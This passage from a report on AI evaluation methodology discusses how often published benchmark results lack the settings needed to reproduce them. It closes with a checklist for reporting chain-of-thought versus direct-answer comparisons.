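Published results often lack the details needed to repeat these checks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score, such as the prompt template, the token limit or whether reasoning was used. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

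Such differences can be larger than many gains from chain-of-thought. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older open-weight model with published MMLU scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% because the test was run with different software. If an evaluator took a chain-of-thought score from one report and a direct score from another, the apparent gain could come entirely from a difference like this.

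Existing guidance covers much of what a report needs. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of the replies and of any judge model's verdicts, along with the prompt templates, model settings and scoring rules. It also asks for the reasoning effort and a measure of uncertainty. Its guidance builds on a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Other standards are narrower, such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

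The guidance from the International Network covers automated tests in general, so a comparison of chain-of-thought with direct answers needs some additions. Ariel and colleagues ask evaluators to state how they obtained the direct answers and to give w for each model. Karmakar and Chatterjee ask for the exact extraction rule and the full wording of the template, including whether the instruction comes before or after the text.

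Some of this work can be automated. Inspect, an open evaluation framework, can run the tests and log the results. Batzner and colleagues provide a converter that puts Inspect's logs into a shared format, which can also store the prompt, reply and score for each question. The cot-baseline package, from Ariel and colleagues, counts w and applies the correction.

A report on a chain-of-thought comparison should state:

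- how the evaluator obtained the direct answers, including the exact request or prefill
- w for each model and task family, and how many of the long replies in a sample contained reasoning
- the shares of unparseable and truncated outputs, for each condition and family
- every prompt template, the extraction rule and whether scoring was strict or by content
- the token limit and the average number of tokens used in each condition, with any reasoning setting
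- the gain for each family with its paired interval, and the weights behind any average
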